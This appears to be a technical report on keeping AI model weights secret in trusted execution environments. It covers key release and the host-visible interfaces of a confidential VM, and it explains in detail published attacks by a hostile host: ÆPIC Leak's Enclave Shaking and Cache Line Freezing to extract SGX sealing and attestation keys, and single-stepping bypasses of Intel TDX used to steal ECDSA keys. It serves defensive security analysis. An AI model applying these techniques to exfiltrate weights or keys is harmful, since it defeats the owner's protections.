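# Host-visible interfaces and the security of AI model weights in trusted execution environments

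## What does a protected environment promise for model weights, and what does the host still control?

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a processor feature that isolates code and data from the rest of the machine, including its operating system, and from its administrators. AI companies use TEEs on the servers that run their models to protect users' messages, the model's replies, and the model's weights. The weights are the numbers, produced by training, that determine how the model turns an input into an output. The largest models have hundreds of billions of weights or more. Anyone who copies the weights and has enough hardware can run the model without its owner's involvement or safeguards.

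Encryption protects model weights on a disk or a network cable, but a computer normally has to decrypt them to run the model. Methods for computing on encrypted data exist, but the security company Pattern Labs and Claude developer Anthropic judge them too immature for the scale and speed that AI needs in their joint paper, *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025). So during inference, the running of a trained model, the weights are in memory as plaintext. On an ordinary server, the operating system, the hypervisor (the software that runs virtual machines), an administrator, or an intruder with administrator rights can read them there.

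The host is the firmware, operating system and hypervisor outside the TEE, along with whoever controls them. A TEE keeps the host out of the protected memory, but the host still starts the protected software, gives it processor time and memory, and carries every byte that enters or leaves.

### Enclaves, confidential VMs and confidential GPUs

Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025), a white paper on running AI features over private messages, adopts the usual definition of a TEE, which comes from the Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry body. A TEE prevents unauthorised parties from reading or changing data while it is in use, and from changing the code that processes it. The hardware must also provide proof of this to a remote party through attestation. It signs a report on the software and firmware running in the TEE, using a key that the manufacturer vouches for, and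 the remote party checks the signature and the report's contents before trusting the machine.

Intel's SGX, an early TEE, protects part of one process. Such an enclave leaves little code to trust, but early TEEs had narrow memory limits and needed purpose-built software, according to MIRI's *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, from an AI safety institute. A confidential VM protects a whole virtual machine with its own operating system. Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP both work this way. Ordinary programs run inside it without changes, which suits a language-model server with its drivers, libraries and enormous files. (Usage of the word "enclave" is loose. Pattern Labs and Anthropic apply it to any TEE, and Amazon's Nitro Enclaves are virtual machines.)

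This convenience requires trusting everything inside the virtual machine. For example, an administrator of Kubernetes, the software that many clouds use to manage their programs, can open a session inside a confidential VM and work there as its most privileged user (Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues, *ENCLAVEX*, 2026). Memory encryption doesn't prevent this, because the session runs inside the protected environment.

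To isolate virtual machines from the host, SEV-SNP uses a separate security processor on the AMD chip. This processor generates an encryption key for each virtual machine and gives it to the memory controllers without revealing it to the host. The controllers encrypt data sent to the memory chips and mix the physical address into the cipher, so an encrypted block can't usefully be moved elsewhere. The main processor also uses a Reverse Map Table for extra checks whenever it translates an address, which keeps the hypervisor from replaying old pages or pointing two addresses at the same page. AMD leaves cache side channels outside the guarantee, so Meta goes too far in concluding that denial of service is the main attack left to a malicious hypervisor. Meta qualifies that conclusion soon afterwards by noting the exclusion.

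Large models do most of their arithmetic on GPUs, which have their own memory and are outside the CPU's protection. NVIDIA's GPU confidential computing (GPU-CC), available since the H100 generation, extends the confidential VM to the GPU. The GPU runs only firmware that NVIDIA has signed, locks its debugging ports and performance counters, and sets up an encrypted session with the driver in the guest (the software inside the confidential VM). A confidential GPU is not enough on its own either, because the program that launches work on it runs on the CPU and handles plaintext prompts and weights there, as Hazy Research's *Mind the Trust Gap* (2025) explains. In practice, a deployment therefore needs a CPU TEE, a GPU TEE, and an encrypted link between them.

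### One set of weights, from disk to inference

Suppose a model owner rents GPU servers from a cloud provider and wants to keep the weights secret from that provider. The steps below follow the reference design by Pattern Labs and Anthropic, with details from existing systems.

The owner first encrypts the weights with a data key. In the common arrangement, a second key, which stays in a key server, encrypts the data key. The encrypted file then goes to ordinary cloud storage, where the provider can copy it at any time. The design accounts for such copying, but a thief could keep the copy and decrypt it later if the data key leaks or someone breaks the cipher.

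Next the host creates the guest. It loads the firmware, the kernel and the kernel's command line, and it could load altered ones. On AMD machines the security processor therefore computes a digest of these images at launch, and each stage of the boot checks the next against a known hash. Meta extends this chain to the application containers. When the guest later asks for an attestation report, the hardware signs the digest together with a public key that the guest has just generated. On Intel machines the guest instead passes its report to a signing enclave on the host, which returns a signed "quote". The guest also checks the GPU. Schambach and colleagues describe how it sends the GPU a random challenge, receives signed measurements of the GPU's firmware and state, and compares them with reference values from NVIDIA. Meta's guest shuts down if they do not match.

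Attestation establishes which code is running, but someone has to read that code to determine whether it is safe to trust with the weights. Pattern Labs and Anthropic want the source to be open to every party and the build to be reproducible, so that each party can compile the program and compare the result with the binary in use.

The next step is key release. The guest opens an encrypted connection to the key server through the host's network and presents its report. The server checks the report, encrypts the data key to the guest's public key and sends it back. The host can see the encrypted message but cannot decrypt it. This exchange must be secure because the host may already have copied the encrypted file, and a key of a few dozen bytes is enough to decrypt it.

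The security of the weights therefore depends partly on who runs the key server. If the owner uses the cloud provider's key service, a thief who takes over the owner's administrator account can edit the access policy, give himself permission to decrypt the weights and steal them without attacking a TEE. Running the server on the owner's own machines prevents this, but the owner must then write the attestation checks correctly. The key server can also run inside the TEE, so that the key never leaves it. RAND, a US research organisation, defines five security levels for weights, and Pattern Labs and Anthropic interpret the top two as in effect requiring a key server inside the TEE. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* assigns key release to a separate authority, which sets the reference values and the policy, and gives application developers neither the keys nor the plaintext weights.

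Once the guest has the key, it copies the encrypted file into its private memory and decrypts it there. The guest needs to copy a file before checking it, because the host could swap the contents of a file in shared memory between the check and the use. Meta's loader copies its containers into the guest first, then measures and verifies them.

The weights now have to reach the GPU, which cannot read the guest's private memory. The driver encrypts them a second time, using a session key negotiated by the guest and GPU, and writes the result to a staging buffer (also called a bounce buffer) in unprotected memory that the host can read. The GPU fetches the data over PCIe, the link between the processor and its expansion cards, and decrypts it. Asad and Grunseid (2026) measured transfers in the opposite direction in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*. While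 8.25 GiB of data moved from a B200 GPU to the guest, they counted 17,505 decryption calls of about 517 kilobytes each, which matches the size of the buffer. The transfer ran at roughly 10 gigabytes a second because a single processor core handles the encryption for each GPU. At that rate, 140 gigabytes of weights, or 70 billion parameters at two bytes each, would take about 14 seconds to load. The host can see when each buffer fills and empties. It can also corrupt the contents, but the cipher, AES-GCM, lets the receiver detect the change.

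Once in GPU memory, the weights are plaintext again. Meta reports that the H100 does not encrypt its memory chips. The GPU relies on internal access rules, and on packaging and speeds that make a physical tap hard. NVLink, the fast connection between GPUs, also carries plaintext in that generation. Asad and Grunseid describe data on the newer Blackwell GPUs as encrypted both on NVLink and in GPU memory. But they work for a confidential-computing company, and they assumed the security guarantee and measured its overhead, so their paper is weak evidence on whether GPU memory is encrypted.

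During inference, the weights stay in place while prompts and replies pass through the staging buffers. Commands to the GPU are also encrypted, and each takes about 12 microseconds longer than usual on a single B200. Asad and Grunseid put the total loss of throughput at 1 to 3 percent for a well-configured system and 30 to 40 percent for software as it ships. Schambach and colleagues measured losses of 35 to 63 percent on an H200 with a small model. The two studies used different hardware, models and serving software, so their results are compatible, but an operator who sees only the larger figures has a reason to leave the protection off.

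### What the host keeps

In the Linux kernel documentation's *Confidential Computing in Linux for x86 virtualization*, Elena Reshetova and Carlos Bilbao add the host to the list of attackers, whereas operating-system developers used to trust the machine beneath the kernel. They count as attack surface every interface between guest and host that the hardware does not protect, including side channels. They leave denial of service out of the threat model because the host keeps full control of the guest's resources and can withhold them at any time. The table draws mainly on their list.

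| Interface | Why the host needs it | What it could expose or alter |
|---|---|---|
| Boot images: firmware, kernel, command line | It creates the guest and has to load something into it | An altered image, which goes unnoticed unless someone checks the attestation |
| Processor scheduling | It shares the cores among several guests | When the guest runs and for how long |
| Memory mapping | It allots physical memory | Which pages the guest touches, and in what order |
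| Interrupts and exceptions | Timers and devices have to signal the guest | The moment at which the guest stops, and the handler that it runs next |
| Device registers, through port I/O or memory-mapped I/O (MMIO, which treats registers as memory addresses) | It emulates or manages most of the guest's devices | Whatever the guest writes to a device, and any value that it reads back |
| PCI configuration space and firmware tables | The guest has to learn what hardware it has | A false description of devices and memory |
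| Hypercalls, the guest's requests to the hypervisor | The guest needs services that only the hypervisor can give | The details of each request, and the answer |
| Shared pages and staging buffers | Devices cannot read private memory | Size, direction and timing of transfers, and the contents if the guest has not encrypted them |
| Storage and network | It carries the encrypted weights and the traffic to the key server | Copies of the ciphertext; messages that arrive late, twice or never |
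| Clock and random numbers | Virtual machines have commonly taken both from the host | A false date, or keys that an attacker can predict |

These interfaces are necessary because a virtual machine would be useless without interrupts or devices, and the cloud provider has to be able to allocate its processors. But a hostile host can misuse them, and researchers distinguish three things it can do.

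A side channel is an indirect signal from which an attacker infers a secret. In Prime and Probe, the attacker fills a cache it shares with the victim, lets the victim run, and then times its own reads from each cache slot. A slow read means the victim has used that slot. If the victim's choice of slot depended on a secret, the attacker has learned something about it.

In an architectural leak, a documented operation returns the secret data itself, so an attacker doesn't have to infer it. For example, a program on the host might read a device register and get leftover bytes from an enclave along with the register's value.

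In an integrity attack, the host changes the protected software's behavior or gives it false information. For example, a host that supplies the clock could set the date back a year so that the guest accepts an expired software image. To guard against this, Meta uses a time counter that the hypervisor cannot influence. The guest sets the counter at boot from an authenticated network time server.

Memory encryption alone stops none of these, because the host doesn't need to read the guest's encrypted memory. When Meta announced its system in April 2025, it acknowledged that researchers had repeatedly shown ways around TEE guarantees.

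### Who uses these systems, and what they hide

Most publicly known systems are designed to hide prompts. Meta's Private Processing, for example, runs WhatsApp AI features such as message summaries inside SEV-SNP guests with H100 GPUs to protect the messages. Meta lists its own malicious or compromised insiders first among the potential attackers. It records digests of the weight files in a log kept by Cloudflare, so outsiders can check that every server runs a model from the log. This check is not meant to keep the weights secret from Meta, which owns them.

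Google's *Private AI Compute* does a similar job for Gemini models, on Google's own AI chips, called TPUs. InfoQ (2025) reported that an AMD-based TEE isolates memory and processing from the host. Google describes a front end on SEV-SNP that passes requests to model servers on a hardened TPU platform, and those servers enter service only after they pass attestation. eWEEK's *Google’s Private AI Compute Mirrors Apple’s Approach to Secure Cloud AI* compares it to Apple's Private Cloud Compute. Cohere, which sells language models to businesses, has a hosted product that runs in a confidential VM. Cohere's *Security Model* lists the infrastructure provider, the serving software, the model provider and Cohere itself among the parties that must not see a customer's prompts.

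Hiding weights is the less common purpose, and the public documents on it are mostly designs and product offers. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* (2025) gives two reasons for the work, listing weight security first and user privacy second. Its design confines decrypted data to a small loader in a separate virtual machine, which accepts only programs that the company has reviewed and signed. Anthropic called this early research and said it would rely on its compute providers to secure the hypervisor and the data centre, because the means of sharing encrypted memory with an accelerator were not yet well established. In that version the hypervisor is trusted, and a hostile one could use much of what the table lists. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* offers model owners a setup on dedicated machines with the infrastructure provider outside the trust boundary.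 Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell confidential computing that a model owner could use to build something similar.

The two purposes use most of the same mechanisms, but different parties check the attestation. A user's device checks it before sending a prompt, and a model owner's key server checks it before releasing a key. Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing* calls for both checks whenever a proprietary model handles private data. The adversary can also differ. A company that runs its own model on its own servers may well want to hide the weights from an intruder or from most of its staff, though not from the company as a whole. For models with dangerous capabilities, Pattern Labs and Anthropic say the owner may want nobody in the company to have direct access to the weights from the start of training.

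*Private AI clouds are the future of inference*, a post on the forum LessWrong, connects protecting weights with protecting user queries. If the servers decrypt the weights only inside the boundary that protects the queries, a thief has to break the same protections to get either. This applies only to the copies on the inference servers. Training usually happens outside a TEE, so weights normally exist in plaintext before anyone encrypts them for serving, and a thief who found a forgotten backup from that stage would not have to break those protections.

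## Can a device register hand protected data to the host?

Device registers have exposed protected data to the host on at least one family of Intel processors. In *ÆPIC Leak* (2022), Borrello, Kogler and colleagues showed that a program with administrator rights could read pieces of SGX enclave memory from the registers of the processor's interrupt controller. They recovered encryption keys this way, including the key that Intel's software used to sign attestation reports. They told Intel about the flaw in December 2021, and Intel published it as CVE-2022-21233 the following August.

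### A page of registers with gaps in it

Each logical core has an interrupt controller, called the local APIC, which receives signals from timers, devices and other cores and passes them to its core. The operating system controls the local APIC through registers. In xAPIC, the older of its two modes, software reaches these registers through a 4-kilobyte memory-mapped page.

Most of this page is unused. It is divided into 16-byte slots, each with a 32-bit (four-byte) value at the front, so a 256-bit register takes up eight slots. Bytes 4 to 15 of each slot have no defined meaning, and Intel tells programmers in its manual not to access them because the processor might hang or return wrong results. On most of the chips that Borrello and colleagues tried, reading these bytes returned only zeros or only ones, or crashed the machine. On chips with Intel's Sunny Cove core design, it returned other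 programs' data.

The leaked data probably comes from a queue between two of the processor's caches. Each core has two private caches, L1 and L2, and shares a larger last-level cache with the other cores. Data moves between caches in 64-byte blocks called cache lines, and a queue called the superqueue holds lines in transit between L2 and the last-level cache. According to the researchers, a read from the APIC page also uses an entry in this queue. The APIC fills in the four defined bytes of each slot but nothing clears the other twelve, so the core receives whatever the previous line left there.

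So 48 of the 64 bytes in an entry can be stale. Only every second cache line leaks, perhaps because lines are transferred in pairs and one overwrites the other. An attacker can therefore read 48 of every 128 bytes, or 37.5 percent of a page.

The researchers identified the queue by elimination. The leak continued after they flushed the L1 cache and cleared the buffers next to it. They saw no leaks of data that stayed in L2, data in the last-level cache that only other cores were using, or memory they had marked as uncacheable. This is good evidence, but they call the queue a hypothesis because they could not observe it directly.

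ÆPIC Leak is an architectural leak because an ordinary load instruction completes and returns the secret bytes to the program. In a transient flaw such as Meltdown (2018), the processor briefly computes with forbidden data and then cancels the work, so the attacker has to infer the data from traces in the cache. Every value from ÆPIC Leak is real data from some program, and an "error" means only that it came from a program other than the intended one. Defences against Meltdown and related attacks don't prevent ÆPIC Leak, and the vulnerable chips already had hardware fixes for those attacks.

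### How the researchers knew where to look

Borrello and colleagues first sorted known processor flaws using the Common Weakness Enumeration, a catalogue of software bug types. Engineers design processors in hardware description languages, which resemble programming languages, so the researchers expected the same kinds of mistake. For each type, they looked for one transient flaw and one architectural flaw. The table gives examples for seven of their nine types.

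| Type of bug | Transient flaw | Architectural flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Use after free | ZombieLoad: a failing load briefly uses old contents of an internal buffer | iTLB multihit: the processor uses an outdated address translation and locks up |
| Out-of-bounds access | Spectre-PHT: the processor reads past the end of an array after guessing a branch wrongly | A 2019 Intel flaw: the integrated graphics could read the first 8 bytes of a cache line used in an enclave |
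| Race condition | Meltdown: forbidden data reaches later instructions before the permission check finishes | AMD's IRETQ bug (a probable case): one thread stalls until its neighbour pauses |
| Incorrect calculation | LVI-FP: later instructions briefly use a wrong floating-point result | The Pentium FDIV bug: some divisions give wrong answers |
| Injection | Load Value Injection: an attacker's data briefly enters the victim's computation | SEVerity: an attacker injects code into a virtual machine protected by AMD's SEV |
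| Confused deputy | SWAPGS: the kernel briefly uses a value that a user program supplied | None found |
| Improper initialisation | CrossTalk: an internal buffer passes on leftovers that nothing has cleared | None found before ÆPIC Leak |

The researchers investigated the gap in the last row by looking for reads where the underlying structure is larger than the value returned. Device registers fit because many of them allow only small, aligned reads. The researchers scanned the device address space page by page while a second program on the same core filled the caches and buffers with known values. If a read returned one of those values, the value had leaked. Each scan took three to four hours, and on the vulnerable chips the scans found leaked values in reads from the APIC page.

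In their paper, Borrello and colleagues describe ÆPIC Leak as the first architectural bug to leak stale data from the processor's internal buffers without a side channel. On their website, they call it the first processor bug able to disclose sensitive data architecturally. That claim is too broad, because their own classification includes the 2019 graphics flaw, which exposed enclave data directly.

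### Choosing what leaks

An attacker who simply reads the APIC page gets whatever last passed through the queue. The attacker can choose only the position within the cache line, which matches the position read in the register page. To steal a particular key, the attacker must get it into the queue and keep it there until the read. The attack does this with two techniques that use powers SGX leaves to the host.

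The first, Enclave Shaking, exploits how SGX manages memory. Protected memory is limited, so the operating system can move enclave pages out to ordinary memory and back. The processor encrypts each page on the way out and decrypts it on return, but the plaintext passes through the caches of the core that moves the page. Even when the enclave isn't running, the host can move the same page back and forth repeatedly to keep sending its contents through the queue.

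The second technique, Cache Line Freezing, selects a line within that page. A thread on the attacker's core keeps reading zero-filled memory at the same position within a page as the target line. This seems to keep the queue entry in use without overwriting the older data. The researchers suspect that the processor marks a line as zero without writing the zeros into the queue. The technique fails when the memory being read contains anything other than zeros, which supports their guess.

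They then removed background noise by comparing the results with reads aimed at a different page, and took the most frequent remaining value as the secret.

The same approach can expose values that the enclave keeps only in the processor's registers. When an interrupt stops the enclave, the hardware saves these registers to a protected page, and the host can shake that page too. By single-stepping the enclave, which means interrupting it after each instruction, the attacker can follow some of the registers through a whole computation. Keeping a key only in registers is therefore not a reliable defence, because the host can force the hardware to write it to memory.

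### What the attack recovered

The researchers measured the attack's speed by filling a page of a test enclave with random data and comparing the leaked bytes with the originals. With 2,000 repetitions of the attack for each line, they recovered 334.8 bytes a second, and 92.2 percent were correct. With 200 repetitions, the speed rose to 1.76 kilobytes a second and the error rate roughly doubled, to 16 percent. At the slower speed, leaking the readable part of one 4-kilobyte page takes about four and a half seconds.

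This is slow for copying large amounts of data but fast enough for keys. The attack recovered a 128-bit AES key from Intel's cryptographic library in 94 of 100 attempts, taking 1.35 seconds on average. The library's AES code is constant-time, meaning that its running time doesn't depend on the key. This is meant to prevent side-channel attacks, but it doesn't protect against an attacker who can read the key directly.

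The attack recovered at least one secret component of a 1,024-bit RSA key in 72 of 100 attempts, taking about 82 seconds on average. In 18 of the failures the single-stepping missed its target instruction, and in the other ten the attack picked up another program's data. An attacker who can restart the enclave can retry after a failure.

The most serious result concerned SGX itself. An enclave uses a sealing key to encrypt data that it stores outside protected memory. Borrello and colleagues extracted the sealing key of Intel's quoting enclave, which signs attestation reports, and used it to decrypt the private attestation key. The decryption passed its integrity check, which confirmed that the sealing key was correct. Someone with the attestation key can forge reports for enclaves that don't exist.

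These results all come from one laptop processor, a Core i5-1035G1. The researchers confirmed that a Xeon server chip leaks too, but did not report speeds for it. They knew where in the code to look for each key, which is a realistic assumption for SGX because the enclave's code is usually not secret and its memory layout is not randomised.

### The conditions for the attack

The attacker needs administrator rights on the host, because ordinary programs can't reach the physical APIC page. Virtual machines normally can't reach it either. The hypervisors the researchers examined give each guest an emulated APIC, and reading it returns no stale data. So a cloud customer can't use ÆPIC Leak against its neighbours, but whoever controls the host can use it against an enclave.

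The secret also has to pass through the physical core on which the attacker runs, but a host using Enclave Shaking can arrange this by moving the page on that core, wherever the enclave normally runs. Hyper-Threading, which lets two threads share a core, speeds up the attack but isn't necessary.

Finally, the processor must be vulnerable. The paper reports the flaw in Ice Lake and Alder Lake chips, sold as Intel's 10th and 12th generation Core processors, and in the Ice Lake version of the third-generation Xeon. Tests of AMD processors from Zen to Zen 3 found none that were vulnerable. The paper lists Tiger Lake, part of Intel's 11th generation, as safe, but the conference slides by Borrello and colleagues mark it as vulnerable, and Intel's table of affected processors (April 2025 version) recommends a software fix for it. Intel's table also includes some Atom-based chips that passed the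 researchers' test, so its longer list is the safer guide for operators.

### MMIO Stale Data

Eight weeks before ÆPIC Leak became public, Intel (2022) disclosed MMIO Stale Data, a set of four flaws that its own employees had found in how its processors handle memory-mapped devices. Like ÆPIC Leak, these flaws involve leftover data and device registers. But ÆPIC Leak occurs because the processor fails to clear the unused part of a reply, whereas in MMIO Stale Data an access to a device moves old data from one internal buffer to another (Linux kernel documentation, *Processor MMIO Stale Data Vulnerabilities*).

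Some device registers mishandle writes that are smaller than the register. If a program writes two bytes, for example, the register may take in more than two, and the extra bytes can be data left over in the core that made the write. This was the only variant that affected most server processors. On desktop and laptop chips, a read from a device can also bring 64 bytes into the core's buffers when the program asked for fewer.

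In some variants, the attacker still needs a transient-execution attack to get the data out of the buffer. In another, Shared Buffers Data Read, software receives the stale data directly, so it is also an architectural leak. It affects desktop and laptop chips and the related Xeon E3 servers. Intel published it before ÆPIC Leak, which is another reason to be careful about calling ÆPIC Leak the "first", though Borrello and colleagues had reported their flaw privately months earlier.

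As a defence, the kernel clears the affected buffers at certain moments, such as just before the processor enters a guest that has access to devices. Complete protection also requires turning Hyper-Threading off. Because the host's kernel has to do the clearing, this defence protects customers from one another but can't protect an enclave from a hostile host. For SGX, Intel issued separate software updates and planned to raise the patch level that attestation requires.

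### Fixes for ÆPIC Leak and their limits

The simplest fix is to stop using the register page. In the newer x2APIC mode, software reaches the APIC through special instructions instead of memory addresses. Intel's manual chapter *Advanced Programmable Interrupt Controller (APIC)* states that the memory-mapped interface is not available in this mode. Borrello and colleagues confirmed that switching to x2APIC stops the leak, and they expected no loss of speed.

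But the host chooses the mode, and SGX is supposed to protect enclaves from the host. *CVE-2022-21233 hw* (Keshri, 2022), an entry in Red Hat's bug tracker, describes Intel's fix. Intel released new microcode, the low-level code inside the processor, that clears the buffers whenever a core leaves an enclave. The fix assumes that Hyper-Threading is off, because otherwise a second thread can read from the queue while the enclave is still running.

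Even with the microcode, the host could exploit the flaw through the ordinary memory that enclaves routinely read, for instance to collect their input. The host decides which physical page lies behind each of those addresses, and could choose the APIC page. The enclave would then receive fragments of its own secrets instead of input, and might act on them in a way that the host can observe. Intel changed its SGX development kit so that enclaves read outside memory in aligned eight-byte blocks, which don't trigger the flaw. Developers had to rebuild their enclaves to benefit, and some of their own code might need changing too. Intel said it expected to fix this with further microcode.

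A remote party also needs to know that the machine has the fix. SGX attestation reports include the microcode's security version, so a key server can refuse machines that are out of date. Intel's *2022.2 IPU* (2022), the security advisory for ÆPIC Leak, announced a "TCB recovery", in which Intel raises the version that counts as current. Until a key server enforces the new version, a hostile host can keep running the old microcode.

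The advisory rates the flaw as medium, at 6.0 out of 10. The score is lower because the attacker needs high privileges. That makes sense for most computers, but anyone who relies on a TEE to keep out such an attacker should treat the flaw as more serious than its score indicates.

Borrello and colleagues considered other defences, all of them burdensome. Flushing every cache at each enclave exit took about 320,000 processor cycles, and again worked only without Hyper-Threading. Programmers could instead store secrets only in the first four bytes of each 16-byte slot, because the APIC always overwrites those bytes. But an interrupt can still force the hardware to save a key from the working registers in a position that leaks, so programmers must also control which registers hold the key.

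### Processors with TDX

The demonstrations all used SGX, but a large model would more likely run in a confidential VM. Intel first offered TDX, its confidential VM technology, on fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon processors (Sapphire Rapids and Emerald Rapids). Intel's table gives both generations the status "Hardware + Software" for ÆPIC Leak, which, according to the table's key, means that the hardware mitigates the flaw but software still has to take some action. The table lists the newer Xeon 6 processors as not affected by ÆPIC Leak, and all of these processors as not affected by the MMIO Stale Data flaws.

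According to a message on the Linux Kernel Mailing List from when developers were adding TDX support, Linux guests use only x2APIC. This doesn't rule out a leak to the host, because the guest's setting controls only its own APIC. As Borrello and colleagues point out, a hostile hypervisor would read from the hypervisor's own APIC page, whatever mode the guest uses.

The answer depends on whether the host can still use xAPIC. According to the help text for the Linux kernel's x2APIC option, some Intel systems from about 2022 onwards are locked into x2APIC mode when SGX or TDX is enabled in the firmware. On such a machine, the host has no memory-mapped APIC page to read. Borrello and colleagues had proposed much the same fix. In case Intel could not enforce x2APIC mode, they suggested including the mode in the attestation, so that the check fails if the host uses xAPIC.

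TDX also depends on SGX, because an SGX enclave signs a TDX guest's quote. Borrello and colleagues warned that an attack on SGX's attestation keys might therefore undermine TDX, though they did not test this. A model owner who uses TDX has a reason to follow SGX flaws even without running any enclaves of their own.

### Later flaws

Intel's *Advisory Guidance*, a list of processor flaws that runs to December 2025, has no later title that describes a stale read from a device register. Its 2025 entries concern branch prediction and the encrypted PCIe link. The closest title, "Trusted Execution Configuration Register Access" from March 2024, refers to access to a register, not to leftover data in one. Intel's *Affected Processors*, as of August 2026, adds a flaw called "Zero-at-ret". Intel fixes it with microcode on Ice Lake servers and lists Sapphire Rapids, Emerald Rapids and Xeon 6 as not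 affected. Titles are weak evidence because they rarely explain a flaw's cause. These lists also don't cover AMD's processors or NVIDIA's GPUs.

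## What can the host do by choosing when and how to interrupt?

An interrupt makes the processor stop the current program and run a short routine called a handler. A confidential VM depends on the host to deliver interrupts from its timers and devices. A hostile host can misuse interrupts even when the processor works as designed, whereas ÆPIC Leak relied on a flaw in certain Intel chips.

The host can time interrupts to stop the guest after every instruction and measure the effects of each one. It can also choose an interrupt type that makes the guest's operating system react to an event that never happened. The timing attacks described below recover small secrets, such as keys, from programs whose behaviour depends on those secrets. Researchers have gained administrator access to whole confidential VMs by injecting false events.

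### Single-stepping a TEE

The host programs the timer in each core's APIC. To single-step a TEE, the host sets the timer to go off just after the processor enters the protected code. The interrupt returns control to the host, which takes its measurements, sets the timer again and lets the TEE continue.

Many instructions take less than a nanosecond, so it's hard to time an interrupt to land after exactly one. *TDXdown* (Wilke, Sieck and Eisenbarth, 2024) describes the usual solution. Before each entry into the trusted environment, the attacker empties the processor's store of recent address translations. The first instruction then has to wait while the processor looks up its addresses again, which leaves a longer window for the interrupt to arrive. The attacker sets the timer slightly early, because they can detect an interrupt that arrives before any instruction has finished and try again,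 but a late one makes them miss an instruction.

In 2017, Van Bulck, Piessens and Strackx published SGX-Step, a toolkit for single-stepping SGX enclaves. In 2023, Wilke and three colleagues applied the technique to SEV-SNP guests with SEV-Step.

Single-stepping makes other side channels much more precise, though it doesn't reveal data by itself. If the host probes the cache while a program runs freely, the result mixes the effects of many instructions, but if it stops the program after each instruction, it can tell which one touched which part of the cache. The host can also interrupt the same instruction repeatedly before it finishes and average the measurements to reduce noise.

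The host can also trace a guest's page faults to see which page of code it is running, and single-step the guest to count the instructions between one fault and the next. If a routine performs an extra subtraction only when a certain bit of a key is 1, the count is higher for a 1 than for a 0, so the host learns the bit. Even if both branches have the same number of instructions, the host can distinguish them when they access memory at different points.

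Programmers can defeat instruction counting by writing code whose execution path and memory accesses don't depend on secrets. But in 2021, Li and colleagues broke code of this kind on AMD's SEV by watching how the encrypted memory changed, so Wilke and colleagues overstate its protection when they say it defeats all known side-channel attacks.

### Intel's countermeasure and TDXdown

Intel's TDX has a built-in defence against single-stepping. The hypervisor can't enter a guest directly and has to go through the TDX module, which is trusted software that runs in a protected processor mode. When an interrupt stops the guest, control returns to this module first, so the module can check for signs of single-stepping before it passes control to the hypervisor.

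The version that Wilke and colleagues studied checked how far the guest's instruction pointer had moved since the last exit and how much time had passed since the guest started running. If the pointer had moved by more than twice the length of the longest x86 instruction, or if at least 4,096 ticks of the processor's timestamp counter had passed, the module treated the interrupt as normal. Otherwise it switched to a prevention mode, in which it blocked all interrupts and ran between 1 and 32 more instructions before returning control to the hypervisor. Because the module picked the number of instructions at random, the hypervisor no longer knew exactly how far the guest had got.

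Wilke and colleagues bypassed the time check by slowing the processor down. The timestamp counter ticks at a constant rate, but the host controls the clock speed of each core. On a Xeon Gold 6526Y with a base speed of 2.8 GHz, they set the guest's core to 800 MHz. At that speed, entering the guest, running one instruction and leaving took more than 4,096 ticks, so the module detected nothing unusual. They stepped through 1.26 million instructions without skipping any. In 0.8 percent of steps no instruction ran, and a cache measurement identified all of these cases.

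They also found an attack, which they named StumbleStepping, on the prevention mode itself. The module runs the extra instructions one at a time, entering the guest separately for each. Each entry accesses a data structure that describes the guest's virtual processor. The hypervisor can't read this structure, but code on another core can detect each access through the cache and so count the instructions. The attack is weaker than full single-stepping because the host can't pause after an instruction of its choice. The counts are noisy, but repeating the measurement fixes that.

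Wilke and colleagues used both techniques to steal private keys for ECDSA, a widely used method of signing data. Each ECDSA signature uses a new random number, and an attacker who learns a few bits of this number for enough signatures can calculate the private key. In two cryptographic libraries, OpenSSL and wolfSSL, the code that brought the random number into the right range went through more loop iterations for some values than for others. Other researchers had noticed this leak and judged it negligible.

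| | OpenSSL, by single-stepping | wolfSSL, by StumbleStepping |
|---|---|---|
| Elliptic curve | brainpoolP224r1 | secp160r1 |
| Signatures observed | 170,000 | 700,000 |
| Signatures that leaked enough to use | 33 | 12 |
| Time to collect them | 94 minutes | 56 minutes |
| Time to calculate the key | 1.5 seconds | 1.7 seconds |
| Slowdown of each signature | About 100 times | About 500 times |

The researchers made the attack easier by calling the libraries from their own program, so they knew where the libraries were in memory. They argue that a real attacker could find these locations by watching memory accesses, as earlier work on AMD had done. The leak was large only for certain elliptic curves, the mathematical settings that ECDSA uses. The results show that instruction counting works on TDX, but not that every ECDSA key in a TDX guest was at risk.

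*TDXDown* (2024), Intel's announcement on the research, rates the single-stepping attack at 2.5 out of 10 and describes it as very little risk in practice. Intel changed the check in version 1.5.06 of the TDX module. It regards this countermeasure as an extra layer of defence, decided that StumbleStepping was outside its scope, and said that the libraries' maintainers had to fix the leaks. Intel is right that better library code would have stopped both key thefts. But relying on that leaves the job to whoever writes the guest's software, and most ordinary programs have branches that depend on the data they process.

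Wilke and colleagues had suggested changing the hardware so it could run a random number of instructions in a single burst. The module would then enter the guest only once, and a host using StumbleStepping would have nothing to count.

### Single-stepping after Intel's fix

Intel's fix stopped all the single-stepping attacks known at the time, but in 2025 Rauscher, Wilke and colleagues got around it in *TDXploit*. They used a guest of their own to work out the new countermeasure's internal state, which let them predict and manipulate its behaviour. They then single-stepped guests with more than 99.99 percent accuracy, which was higher than they could reach without the countermeasure.

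They also found that the processor's cache-flush instruction bypassed Intel's defences against cache attacks, which let them monitor any memory location in a guest. This was enough to recover a key from an old-fashioned AES implementation that uses lookup tables, after 8,986 encryptions. By combining this monitoring with single-stepping, they recovered the secret behind one-time login codes from a single run of the program.

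TDXploit takes 3.7 milliseconds per step. A server core can run about three billion instructions in a second, and stepping through that many would take about 128 days. Single-stepping is therefore practical for short routines that handle a key, but not for following a large model's entire computation.

On a model server, one such routine decrypts the data key during key release. A host that learned the guest's private key could use it to decrypt the data key, and then the weights. The ECDSA attacks needed hundreds of thousands of signatures from the same key, which a guest doesn't produce if it generates a new key at each start and uses it once. But the attack on login codes needed only one run, so using a key once is not a complete defence.

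### Heckler: a system call that no program made

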